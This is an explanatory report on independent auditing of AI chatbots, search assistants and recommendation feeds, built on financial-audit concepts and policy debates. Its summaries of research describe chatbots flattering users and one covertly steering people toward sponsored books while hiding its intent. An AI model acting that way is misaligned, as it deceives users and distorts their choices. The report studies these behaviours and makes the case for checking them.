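# Independent audit of AI systems that influence what people believe and do

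## What an audit is and which AI systems are in question

In an audit, an outsider tests a claim against agreed rules and reports the result to people who need to rely on the claim. The best-known kind is the audit of company accounts, in which managers state what the company owns, owes and earns, and a separate accounting firm checks those statements. Assurance is the broader term. It means an evidence-based conclusion, by someone other than the party making a claim, that raises others' justified confidence in the claim.

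Companies that run chatbots, search assistants and recommendation feeds make claims about them, for instance that a chatbot treats political parties even-handedly or does not flatter its users. They mostly check these claims themselves. A company's statement that its own system meets a standard is self-reported assurance if nobody outside the company has checked it. Financial auditors do not rely on such assurance, because managers gain from a favourable answer. People disagree about whether the same rule should apply to AI companies.

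### The five elements

The general rules for such work are in *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2013), or ISAE 3000. It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards accountants use around the world. ISAE 3000 covers subjects other than past financial statements, which have their own audit standards. Examples are sustainability reports and compliance with a law. ISAE 3000 would also cover audits of AI systems.

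Suppose a furniture wholesaler states that its warehouse held 10,000 chairs worth £500,000 on 31 December, and a bank has lent money against them. In practice, the £500,000 figure would usually be part of a set of accounts.

An assurance engagement needs three parties. The wholesaler is the responsible party, which is accountable for the chairs. The auditor examines the chairs, and the bank is the intended user, which will rely on the auditor's report. A count that the wholesaler orders only for its own planning is not assurance in this sense, because it isn't meant to give anyone else confidence.

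The standard distinguishes the subject matter (the chairs) from the information that results when someone measures it (the £500,000). Usually the company measures the subject matter and the auditor checks the result, but the standard also allows a "direct engagement", in which the auditor takes the measurement. That option could matter for AI, where a company may have published no figure to check.

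Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. Accounting rules value the chairs at what they cost, or at what they would sell for if that is less. Without such a rule, "worth £500,000" has no fixed meaning. Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and users must be able to see them. Different criteria can suit the same subject. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, with different results. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the auditor can report on that aspect alone, but may have to make clear that the report does not cover the whole subject.

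The auditor also needs enough evidence of good enough quality. In the warehouse this means choosing a sample of pallets, counting the chairs, opening some boxes, and comparing the records with suppliers' invoices and recent selling prices. The last element is a written report that names the criteria, summarises the work and gives a conclusion.

### How sure the auditor is, and of what

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, expressed as a positive statement that the stock figure complies with the rules in all material respects. Limited assurance comes from less work and is expressed negatively, as a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. The auditor might question the warehouse manager and compare quarterly totals, but count few chairs or none. The report must then tell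 readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level are also unsuitable for the other.

Auditing textbooks often express the difference as a product of three risks. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the stock figure is seriously wrong before anyone checks it, the wholesaler's own controls miss 50% of such errors, and the auditor's tests miss 10% of the errors that remain. The chance of a serious error that nobody catches is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. If lighter tests miss 50% of the remaining errors, the chance is 10%. These numbers are invented, and the IAASB considers assessing these risks a matter of judgement, not precise measurement. It also accepts that the risk almost never reaches zero, partly because auditors test samples and partly because much evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

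In an audit, an error is "material" if it is large enough that it could change what users of the report decide. Twelve missing chairs, worth £600, would not change the bank's decision about the loan, but 3,000 probably would. Small errors can also be material in combination, so the auditor keeps a running list of them. The threshold depends on who is relying on the figure and for what, which is easy enough to work out for a bank and a warehouse but much less obvious for a chatbot with millions of users.

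Auditors do not always reach a clean conclusion. If a locked storeroom kept the auditor from seeing 600 of the chairs, the report might give a qualified conclusion, accepting the figure "except for" that room. If errors affect the whole figure, the conclusion is adverse. If the auditor could not get into most of the warehouse, the auditor should issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor reaches no conclusion. If the client's proposed terms restrict access so much that the auditor could not conclude anything, the auditor must decline the job as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it.

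All of this depends on independence, the auditor's freedom from interests, pressures and controls that could bias its work or its report. The accountants' ethics code, which ISAE 3000 relies on, requires independence both of mind and in appearance, since a bank cannot know what the auditor is thinking. An auditor's independence is threatened if the auditor owns shares in the wholesaler, set up the stock records it would now be checking, has grown too friendly with the managers over many years, or fears losing a large client.

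### What an audit is not

In AI, people also use the word "audit" for several other activities, including evaluation and red-teaming. An evaluation measures how a system performs on a set of tasks. The results can give an auditor evidence, but the company may run the evaluation itself, and a score alone is not a conclusion, judged against criteria, that outsiders can rely on. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A successful attempt reveals a weakness, but an unsuccessful one still doesn't tell outsiders whether the system meets the criteria an audit would apply.

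Certification is the issuing of a certificate that a product or process meets a published standard. It may be based on an audit, but a warehouse with certified stock-keeping procedures can still report the wrong number of chairs. Internal review is done by the company's own staff. An outside auditor may use their work after assessing how objective and competent they are and whether they work systematically.

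Outside firms also sell services that look like audits. In a consulting engagement, the firm generally works only for the client's use and benefit. Under "agreed-upon procedures", the firm performs steps agreed with the client and reports the facts, such as that it opened 40 boxes and 38 held chairs. The IAASB does not count agreed-upon procedures as assurance, because the firm draws no conclusion and does not take responsibility for deciding which steps were enough.

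### The AI systems

This report is about auditing influential AI systems, meaning those whose outputs affect what many people believe or do. There are four main kinds, which influence people in different ways.

A recommendation feed chooses which posts a person sees and in what order. The evidence on whether this changes political views is mixed. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which academics ran in cooperation with Meta, the owner of both platforms, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching in both directions. In summer 2023, without the platform's cooperation, they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Among people who started on the chronological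 feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one shifted toward conservative positions by about 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and news questions. Switching people off the algorithmic feed had no measurable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. Neither switch changed party loyalty, and the study covered only one platform in one summer.

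Search assistants answer a question directly, so the user may never evaluate the pages behind the answer. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on disputed health topics, some with an AI summary stressing benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes toward the side they stressed by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries stressing harms clearly affected support for policies.

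The influence can also be commercial. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using ordinary search that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

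General chatbots such as ChatGPT also hold conversations and give personal advice. One worry is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic one ended up about one point surer that they were right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of advice.

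Companion chatbots present themselves as friends or partners. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder and assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions increased people's sadness at ending conversations by 6 points out of 100, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. The results of a much smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), do not point toward dependence. Only 22% of its chatbot users kept going after the study ended, compared with 62% of a group that had played word games. Companion chatbots have no sharp boundary as a category, since a third of the participants Kirk and colleagues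 surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots.

### How far AI can persuade

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three studies with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking with one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

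The average persuasive setup moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Packing the conversation with factual claims did help, but it made the claims less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A later release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The developer's further training had changed both persuasiveness and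 accuracy while the product name stayed the same.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, comparing AI models with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

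Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt lied to. This is probably the most discouraging number in the study for anyone hoping that users will check these systems for themselves.

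But among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who exchanged typed messages with a stranger about political topics for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do unprompted.

Changing what people think is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the setups that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. An auditor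 who measured only shifts in opinion could therefore miss a system that was good at getting people to act.

In all three projects, the researchers told the models to persuade. The results show what the technology can do when used that way, but not whether any company's ordinary product pushes its users toward a view. That depends on training, hidden instructions and commercial arrangements, which the company knows about but its users mostly do not.

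When a company says that its assistant does not steer people politically, the public is in roughly the same position as the bank would be if it had only the wholesaler's word for the chairs. The bank is better off in one respect, because everyone agrees on what a chair is and how to value it. People disagree about whether claims about influential AI systems should need outside verification at all, and if so, who should do it, against what criteria and with how much access. Some think company testing and disclosure are enough, at least for now. Others want professional audits like those in finance, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms and search engines. Others put more trust in researchers who test systems without the company's invitation, and sceptics expect formal audits to reassure the public without informing it much.

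## Why financial audit does not rest on the company's own word

A bank that lends against a wholesaler's 10,000 chairs could take the wholesaler's word about them. Banks often do this with small customers on small matters, and usually nothing goes wrong. The American Accounting Association's *A statement of basic auditing concepts* (1973) names four conditions that make someone's word insufficient and create a demand for audit: conflict of interest, consequence, complexity and remoteness.

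People who prepare information have a conflict of interest when they gain from readers believing it. The wholesaler wants the loan, so it has a reason to count generously. Even an honest manager can be too hopeful about whether last year's unsold chairs will ever sell, and the bank can't tell whether the manager's estimate is based on hope or knowledge.

Consequence means that readers could lose something by acting on a wrong figure, as the bank would if it lent against chairs that were not there. Complexity means that readers could not judge the figure even with all the papers in front of them. Counting chairs is simple, but valuing slow-selling stock or a twenty-year contract takes training. Remoteness means that readers cannot inspect what the figure describes, because of distance, cost, lack of time or having no right to enter. Someone with £200 of shares in a company has no right to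 enter its warehouse, and the trip would not be worth making for such a small holding.

None of the four conditions depends on whether a particular company is honest. An honest wholesaler suffers because it gives the bank the same kind of document that a crooked one does.

### Why an honest company would pay for a check

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) why managers might want someone to check on them. Outside investors expect managers to put their own interests first, so they pay less for the company's shares. The original owners bear that loss, but they can reduce it by accepting limits on what they can do. One of the paper's examples is a promise to have a public accountant audit the books.

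Suppose half the companies for sale are worth 100 and half are worth 60, and all of them issue the same glowing report. Buyers who cannot tell them apart pay the average, 80, so the owner of a company worth 100 loses 20 on the sale and the owner of one worth 60 gains 20. George Akerlof used this reasoning in 1970 to explain the market for used cars. If a credible check would raise the price of the better company to 100, its owner gains by paying any fee below 20. With a fee of 5, the owner keeps 95 instead of 80.

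Once the better companies publish audited accounts, buyers can take a company's lack of them as a sign that it is worth 60. That inference can also push companies into paying too much for audits. If the fee is 30, no good company would want to be the first to buy an audit, because it would be left with 70 instead of 80. But if all the other good companies already have one, the only holdout sells for 60, so it would do better to buy an audit and keep 70.

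So far the audit has only moved money between owners. In Jensen and Meckling's own case, it also changes what managers do. Suppose a founder sells a company worth 100 but stays on to run it, and could spend 40 of the company's money on private comforts worth only 25 to the founder. Buyers expect this and pay 60, so the founder ends up with 60 plus 25, or 85. An audit that would expose the spending costs 5. With the audit, the founder doesn't spend the 40, so buyers pay 100 and the founder keeps 95 after paying for the audit.

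This works only if buyers can trust the audit. If auditors passed every client that paid them, the companies worth 60 would buy clean reports too, and the price would return to 80. Occasional errors also make an audit less valuable. Suppose every company has an audit and the auditor wrongly passes one in four of those worth 60. Buyers will then pay 92 for a company with a clean report, and the most an honest owner would pay for the audit falls from 20 to 12. An auditor that goes easy on one client, as Enron's did, therefore also harms its honest clients.

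The argument that honest companies will buy audits without a law is also incomplete, because suppliers, lenders and future shareholders can all use audited accounts without having paid for them. Clive Lennox, an accounting professor, made this point in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA. He compared audits with street lighting, which people would buy too little of if everyone had to decide alone. But when the law requires every company to have an audit, nobody can learn anything from which companies would have chosen one.

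### The fraud at McKesson & Robbins

American companies were already paying outside auditors in the 1930s, but a fraud at McKesson & Robbins showed how weak an audit could be. McKesson was a large drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Price Waterhouse, a leading accounting firm, audited its accounts every year. McKesson's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a swindler with two earlier convictions.

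Musica and his brothers, who also used false names, ran a crude-drugs department whose business was largely fictitious. The brothers forged invoices and shipping papers to make it appear that the company bought drugs from Canadian suppliers, kept them in the suppliers' warehouses and sold them abroad through a trading firm called W. W. Smith & Company. By the end of 1937, about $19 million of the company's $87 million in reported assets did not exist. Roughly $10 million of that was inventory and $9 million was money that customers supposedly owed.

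The auditors compared the stock records with the purchase invoices and the customers' balances with the sales invoices. The documents matched because the same few people had produced them. The auditors did not inspect the drugs or write to the customers. American practice at the time required neither, and auditors commonly accepted a certificate from management that the stock was there.

The company's own treasurer, Julian Thompson, exposed the fraud in 1938. He had grown suspicious of W. W. Smith & Company and found that the credit reports on it, supposedly from the agency Dun & Bradstreet, were forged. Musica shot himself that December. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings and concluded in 1940 that Price Waterhouse had largely followed the accepted procedures, but without enough vigilance or curiosity.

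The profession had already changed its procedures in 1939, when the American Institute of Accountants made two steps a normal part of an audit wherever they were practicable and reasonable. Auditors were to attend the client's stock count and write to customers asking them to confirm what they owed. Both steps provide evidence from outside the company's own records. Faking a warehouse full of stock is much harder than faking a ledger entry, and a real customer who owes nothing will usually object to a letter claiming otherwise. A determined forger could still defeat either step. The Musicas, for example, might have signed and returned a letter sent to an address they controlled.

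### Managers' reports with and without an auditor's

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires the managers of listed companies to report every year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. Internal controls are routines that catch mistakes and theft, such as a rule that the employee who orders stock cannot also approve the payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to examine the controls and give its own opinion, which accountants call an attestation. Smaller companies must provide the managers' report but not the auditor's opinion. Researchers can therefore compare companies' own reports on their controls with reports that an outsider has checked.

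*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, while operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that had left bad controls unfixed. It also estimates that share prices would have fallen by $935 million sooner if these companies had admitted the problems. This last figure is a different kind of cost, because a shareholder who sold before the bad news gained what the buyer lost. The $719 million is therefore safer to compare with the savings, and it is nearly twice as large. Shareholders of every exempt company benefited from the savings, but the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported.

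The main weakness of this estimate is that Ge and colleagues had to infer which exempt companies were hiding problems, because no auditor had tested those companies' controls. If some of the companies they identified were simply doing badly, some of the lost performance would have happened anyway.

A later change in the law produced evidence less favourable to auditors. In 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to most companies with annual revenue under $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (Whited, 2024) compared these companies with others that still needed the attestation. Few of the newly exempt companies kept paying for one, yet there was no sign that their controls or accounts had become worse, as measured by the weaknesses that managers reported, misstatements or unusual accounting adjustments. The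 first measure is a poor one here, since managers may report fewer weaknesses when no auditor is checking. The other two are harder to dismiss, although misstatements can take years to surface.

The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) proposes exempting another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that still need an attestation. The SEC's economists considered a 2011 staff study, which concluded that auditors' testing generally revealed problems that managers had not disclosed. But they pointed out that much of the research dates from the 2000s, and that auditors must now consider a company's controls during the ordinary audit of its accounts. The attestation may therefore add less than it once did.

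It is also expensive. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 that year, probably in part because of the new requirement. Small companies pay the most relative to their size.

Fewer than 6% of exempt companies bought an attestation voluntarily in 2024. By the reasoning about companies worth 100 and 60, well-run companies should have been keen to buy one to set themselves apart, but most evidently did not think it worth the fee. The SEC's economists suggested that managers are usually the best judges of this, but conceded that managers may ignore benefits to people outside the company. Either could explain the low figure, so it doesn't settle whether the attestation is worth its cost.

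The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) warned that the proposed exemption may be too broad, though the Center represents audit firms, which earn fees for attestations. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami without that interest, made a similar complaint. He told the SEC that having no attestation would become the norm, applying to about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC had analysed. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) reported in late November that the SEC expected to issue final rules in early 2027.

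All these companies, exempt or not, still have outside auditors for their accounts, so the research measures what a second layer of checking adds. It provides little evidence about companies with no outside checks. The better evidence on those comes from private businesses.

### What lenders pay attention to

Most private companies in the United States do not have to have an audit, and banks lend to them with or without one. In *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, Minnis (2010) analyzed 26,005 yearly records from 2001 to 2008, drawn from confidential accounts he obtained from a company that supplies data to accountants and banks. Just under a quarter of the companies had an audit. After adjusting for the kinds of company that choose one, he estimated that audited companies paid 0.64 percentage points less interest, or $6,400 a year less on a $1 million loan.

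In looking for the reason, Minnis found that interest rates followed the figures in audited accounts more closely than those in unaudited ones, which suggests that lenders gave the audited figures more weight. Lenders had some reason to do so, because profits in audited accounts better predicted the company's cash flow the following year. The improvement came mostly from the parts of profit that depend on managers' estimates. Both the interest saving and the gain in accuracy were largest at smaller companies, where in-house accounting tends to be weaker.

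The interest saving is uncertain. *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Cassar, 2011) points out that Minnis had no information on the type of loan, the collateral or the owner's credit history, all of which affect interest rates. Minnis also lacked the rates themselves, so he calculated them from interest paid and debts owed, two figures that an audit may itself correct. To separate the effect of an audit from the choice to have one, he relied on differences between states in how common audits were, which he attributed to state regulation. Cassar doubted that regulation could explain a range from 8.1% to 38.5%.

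Cassar then used a Federal Reserve survey of small businesses. Once he accounted for company size, the link between audits and lower interest rates shrank and could have been due to chance. But he also cited a study of private Korean companies by Jeong-Bon Kim and colleagues, in which borrowing costs fell for companies that went from having no audit to having one. That comparison is stronger because it compares each company with itself, but a company may well choose its first audit in a year when other things are also going well.

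All the unaudited companies in Minnis's study had an outside accountant who at least put their accounts together, so they were not relying entirely on their own word. Some also had a review, which gives limited assurance. His estimate therefore compares full audits with a mix of no checks and light ones.

A lender may learn something from a company's willingness to be audited, as well as from the audit itself. *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (Lennox and Pittman, 2011) isolated the effect of this willingness by studying small British companies after a change in the law made audits voluntary for many of them in 2004. Of 5,139 such companies, 3,440 kept the audit and 1,699 dropped it at once. Those that kept it had the same assurance as before, yet their credit ratings improved, so the rating agencies must have been responding to the choice. The ratings of those that dropped it fell,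 but this is harder to interpret because they lost the assurance and revealed that they preferred not to be audited at the same time. Ratings are also opinions about credit risk, and the study did not show that the companies that kept the audit were more likely to repay.

The newest evidence on interest rates points the other way. Ichev, Koren and colleagues (2026), in *Cost of debt for private firms revisited*, studied 7,420 small private companies between 2006 and 2022, none of which had to have an audit. Those that chose one paid interest rates about 1.7 percentage points higher or more, and using one of the four largest audit firms made no difference. Their profits also predicted later performance less well, the reverse of what Minnis found. Ichev and colleagues' explanation is that risky companies that would otherwise struggle to borrow get an audit so that a bank will lend to them at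 all, and then pay a rate that reflects the risk.

In the worked example the good companies bought audits, whereas here the buyers are often the doubtful ones. An audit that turns a refusal into an expensive loan still helps both lender and borrower, so the higher rate doesn't show that verification is worthless. It does mean that the value of an audit can't be read directly from the interest rate. Overall, the research supports fairly well the claim that outsiders treat a checked report differently from an unchecked one. The evidence that checking makes reports more accurate is positive overall but mixed, and it varies with the companies studied.

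### A chatbot maker's claim

A company that says its chatbot does not steer users toward a political side has a conflict of interest at least as strong as the wholesaler's. Users, regulators and business customers would like the statement to be true, and the company gains if they believe it. The company may also gain from the behaviour it denies. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiment preferred the flattering chatbot, so a company that claims not to flatter is promising to give up something customers reward.

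A chatbot's political behaviour is also harder to measure than a warehouse's stock. A warehouse manager can have someone count the chairs, but a chatbot's behaviour depends on how people phrase their questions, what they said earlier and what hidden instructions the company has added, so the company has to test a sample of conversations and generalise. The managers Jensen and Meckling describe know the truth and have a reason to hide it, whereas a chatbot company can report honestly and still be wrong. An outside check could correct honest mistakes as well as catch deliberate misreporting.

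Consequence is less straightforward. If chatbots shift opinions even slightly, the total effect across millions of users could be large. But each user loses little, and part of the harm falls on voters who never used the product. Few people base decisions on a company's statement about political balance the way the bank does on the stock figure. Schools, government buyers, insurers and investors are more likely to do so.

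This weakens the economic argument for audit more than it weakens the case for checking. The owner of the company worth 100 wanted an audit because doubtful buyers would pay only 80. Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, so their doubts cannot lower the price. If users also prefer the flattering version, a company that proved its chatbot did not flatter might lose customers to a company that offered no proof. Chatbot companies may therefore buy too little verification if left to themselves, for the same reason Lennox gave for small companies' audits, but to a greater extent.

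Like readers of a company's accounts, chatbot users are remote from the evidence they would need to check what the company says. Each user sees only their own conversations, where a slant can be invisible. If a chatbot favours one party in 55% of its political answers, where a balanced one would do so in 50%, someone who asks 20 questions should expect 11 answers on that side instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across 2,000 answers the expected numbers are 1,100 and 1,000, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The company has records of that many conversations and the user does not. Later events also don't expose a false statement about a chatbot's slant as they do a false statement in accounts. A company with invented stock eventually has trouble paying its debts, but a chatbot with a political slant can go on working well.

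*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside audits of the leading AI developers. It says that public information seldom shows the exact conditions of a company's tests, whether the results carry over to ordinary use, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Much of this detail is confidential for good reasons, the paper argues, so publishing more of it can help only to a limited extent.

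However, people outside a company can question its chatbot, even though they cannot inspect its ledger. A researcher with an ordinary account and a modest budget could collect those 2,000 answers without asking permission, although they would not show what the chatbot tells people who phrase things differently or whose earlier conversations it remembers. In this respect, the public has much better access to a chatbot than the shareholders of McKesson & Robbins had to its Canadian warehouses.

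An auditor who read only the company's own test results would repeat Price Waterhouse's mistake, with less excuse. The equivalent of attending the stock count is fairly easy, since auditors can ask the AI system their own questions from accounts that the company does not recognise. If the company supplied records of real conversations, the auditor could also do the equivalent of sending letters to customers by asking a sample of users, with their consent, whether the records matched what they saw on their screens.

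## The case for relying on companies' own testing and disclosure

A company knows how it trained its chatbot, what worries its staff and what next week's update will change, while someone testing the chatbot from an anonymous account knows none of this. Many people in the industry therefore think companies should keep testing their own systems and publishing the results, and bring in outsiders only where that helps.

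Several trade groups argued for relying on companies' own testing and disclosure when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability in 2023. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, the Developers Alliance wrote that "AI accountability measures should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed". The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, asked the government to let industry assess itself. TechNet, a technology lobby group, considered mandatory independent audits premature.

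### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the most careful version of this view. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but "do not replace" it, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. Outsiders might re-run the company's tests, examine whether those tests measure the right thing, or apply their own methods. They might also provide expertise the company lacks, such as in biology, though an expert in that role is closer to a temporary employee than an auditor.

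The Forum was writing mainly about catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and did not cover broader AI auditing. But its point about knowledge applies to influence too. An engineer who knows that the latest round of training gave more weight to users' ratings has a reason to check for flattery, while an outsider who doesn't know this would have to think of checking unprompted.

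Chatbots also change much faster than company accounts do. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the model's first year. A yearly audit could have tested one version and reported on it after most users had moved to another.

Companies have resisted delays much shorter than a year. In 2026 the White House drafted an order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reported that the draft allowed up to 90 days before release, that technology companies wanted 14, and that the order signed in June set 30. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, had warned that the measure would slow American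 companies in their race with China. But the industry was divided, and OpenAI supported the original draft, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). The dispute was about security checks before release, whereas an audit of a chatbot already in use need not delay anything.

Outside access can also lead to leaks. The Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need, and wants companies to protect their training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For influential AI systems, users' conversations may be more sensitive, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Each auditor who holds a sample of these conversations adds another possible source of leaks. But financial auditors routinely see payrolls and unpublished contracts under a duty of confidentiality, so the risk of leaks is a better reason to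 vet auditors and limit what they can copy than to keep them out.

### The missing standard

Aaron Cooper, vice president of the software trade group BSA, argued that "until there's a standard to audit against, an audit wouldn't have any meaning" (Ng, 2024, *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*). He preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system, because companies can do them today. BSA (2024) accepts that outside audits are common in finance and cybersecurity, but points out that those fields have strong standards and robust oversight.

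In *Role of Standards* (2024), the NTIA partly agreed, describing the shortage of accepted technical standards as a barrier to assurance. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) still had no common rules for working with companies or for what their reports must include, although several groups had voluntarily adopted a standard for the conditions they need.

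This objection applies to self-assessment too. If nobody can say how much flattery is too much, a company's verdict that its chatbot passes means no more than an auditor's would. The company can still usefully find and fix faults without a pass mark, but that gives outsiders little reason for confidence. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* quotes a commenter who called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

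Defenders of self-assessment can answer that companies risk penalties for lying. Consumer law in the United States already forbids deceptive claims about products, and a company caught making one may lose customers. Companies can also be sued over harm their products cause. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) reported that OpenAI faced seven new lawsuits in one week of November 2025, including one alleging that ChatGPT's flattery helped push a Wisconsin man into a psychotic episode. These suits allege that the product was dangerous, which is different from alleging that the company misdescribed it. They also depend on someone having suffered a serious injury and connecting it to the chatbot. A slight political slant spread over millions of conversations would not give anyone such an injury to sue over.

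### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

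Under the accord, each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team to make sure they work. It should also work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The words "or evaluator" give companies considerable latitude, since an evaluation need not end in an audit conclusion.

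The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out that it also has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish their findings. The public might therefore have to rely on a company's own account of what its auditor concluded.

The accord names three risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It also has a general line about technology behaving "as intended", which could cover political slant or flattery. But a company could carry out every specific commitment without anyone examining how its chatbot influences people.

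At a meeting on 3 December, the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

Zuckerberg argued that the accord's layers of audit and review should give people more confidence in the technology. Eastland recalled in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Sacks, who attended the signing lunch, had earlier dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". By signing, the six companies accepted more outside checking than the trade groups had wanted in 2023. Their position is now close to the Forum's, with an outsider, apparently of the company's choosing, added to internal testing.

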